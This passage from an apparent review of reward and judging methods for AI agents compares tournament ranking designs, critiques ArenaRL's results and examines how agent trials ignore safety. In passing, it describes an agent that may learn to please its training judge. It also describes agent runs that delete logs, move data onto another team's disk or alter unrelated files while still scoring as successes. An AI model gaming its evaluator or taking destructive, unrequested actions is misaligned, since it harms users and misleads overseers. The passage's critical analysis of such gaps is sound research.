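- **Seeded knockout:** the anchor method gives a rough ranking, and a knockout follows in which the strongest attempts start against the weakest.
- **Double elimination:** an attempt goes out after two defeats, and the first matches are random.
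- **Swiss system:** attempts with the same record meet each other for a fixed number of rounds.

For each design, the table shows the number of comparisons for eight attempts and the results of the agents trained with it. The win rate is how often judges preferred the agent's travel plan to one by a strong commercial model, leaving out ties. Before this training, the agent's win rate was 16.4 per cent.

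| Design | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout ranks attempts almost as accurately as a round robin, with half as many comparisons. But the table shows how well the trained agents performed, not how accurate the rankings were. A direct test would compare each tournament's ranking with a trusted one.

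The differences are also small for a test of 250 questions, where the margin of error on a single win rate is about six points. All five designs probably helped, and seeding may be useful, but the results are too imprecise to show that the seeded knockout is as good as the round robin.

After the tournament, the system converts each attempt's place into a reward:

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1),

where N is the number of attempts and the winner has rank 0. It then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation as before. With eight attempts, the winner always ends up with about +1.53 and the last attempt with −1.53.

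These rewards are the same whether all eight plans are excellent, terrible or practically identical, so they can still exaggerate small differences. Ranking helps only if the judge is better at telling similar attempts apart when it evaluates them together.

### What ArenaRL's results show

The main experiment used a seeded knockout with 16 attempts per travel task and 8 per research task. The table compares the knockout with GRPO and GSPO, two training methods that used a separate score for each attempt.

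| Training | Win rate, travel | Win rate, research reports | Research tasks with a valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

Comparison may not be the only cause of these large differences. The judge in ArenaRL was given the whole attempt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO was given only the answer. An agent can learn to research a trip more carefully if its reward depends on the research. A fair test of comparison would have given both judges the whole attempt.

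In the research tasks, many attempts reached the length limit before the agent could finish its report, and the win rates cover only finished reports. GRPO's 25.2 per cent win rate therefore comes from just 17 of the 100 tasks. Much of ArenaRL's practical advantage came from its agent nearly always finishing. Judging whole attempts may have encouraged this by penalising wasteful searches, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of comparison.

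The evaluation was not fully independent either. Qwen3-Max judged the tournaments during training and was also one of the two models that judged the final results, so an agent that had learned to produce what Qwen3-Max rates highly would have an advantage. This advantage could explain part of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the other evaluator came from a different company and the model evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9 per cent of the time.

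On writing tasks, where the final evaluation scored each text separately, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 points, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 73.0 for GSPO. Unlike in Bansal and colleagues' study, the advantage of using comparisons carried over to separate scoring.

Zhang and colleagues also report a trial on data from Amap, a Chinese map service that helped to develop the method. On complex travel requests, the company's main measure of success rose from 69 to 80 per cent. The trial is closer to real use than a benchmark, but the result is hard to interpret because the researchers don't define the measure.

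Training data can also contain cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) treats a judge's verdicts as a network of wins and losses, finds the groups of answers caught in cycles, and removes the comparisons responsible before training another judge on the rest. This is sensible if the cycles come from random error, but if they come from conflicting criteria, as in the disk example, the filter discards the cases where clearer weights in the rubric would help most. Removing cycles also can't correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

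### Success and safety

Most of these trials measured whether an agent did its job, not whether it did so safely.

| Trial | What counted as success | Harm, permission or reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Critic for search agents | A correct answer | Not measured |
| OS-Oracle | An action that advances the task; a completed task | Not measured |
| Bel | An action that matches the recorded one; a completed task | Not measured |
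| Behavior Judge | A completed task | Not measured separately |
| ArenaRL | A plan, report or text that judges prefer | Not measured |
| Constitutional AI | A reply that people find helpful and harmless | Harm in text only |

Constitutional AI is the exception, but it dealt with an assistant's written replies rather than actions on a computer. A harmful reply can't delete a company's order records unless someone acts on it.

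The tasks explain some of the gaps. A search agent that sends a bad query wastes time but damages nothing. ArenaRL's travel agents only looked up places, routes and timetables, and their flight and train tools returned simulated results. Permission and reversibility hardly arise in such tasks, so the trials are poor evidence about an agent that can delete files.

Computer-use agents can do real damage. Wu and colleagues cite irreversible actions as a reason to build critics, but their human experts labelled only whether an action advanced the task. Deleting the old logs could earn a "yes" because it would advance the task of freeing the disk. When Fan and colleagues tested on recorded steps, they counted a click as right if it landed within 14 per cent of the screen from the recorded one, so a click on "Delete" could count when the recorded click was on the "Archive" button next to it. Their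 tests of pointing accuracy required the click to land inside the target.

Under Behavior Judge's guidelines, the agent should choose the safest options when the user expresses safety concerns, and the judge should prefer a run that reports that a task is impossible to one that completes it incorrectly. These rules may have prevented some harm, but the success rate doesn't measure that. A run that did what the user asked and also changed an unrelated file would pass unless the script checked that file.

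Choosing between finished runs also creates a risk that choosing between proposals doesn't, because the agent has already carried out all ten runs, including the nine that the judge rejects. This is harmless if each run has its own copy of the computer and the system discards the losing copies. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* warns that separate copies don't fully isolate tasks involving email, cloud storage or shopping carts, because the runs share those services. In the disk example, all ten runs could move logs to the other team's disk before the judge read any of the narratives. The judge needs to assess actions like that before the agent takes them.
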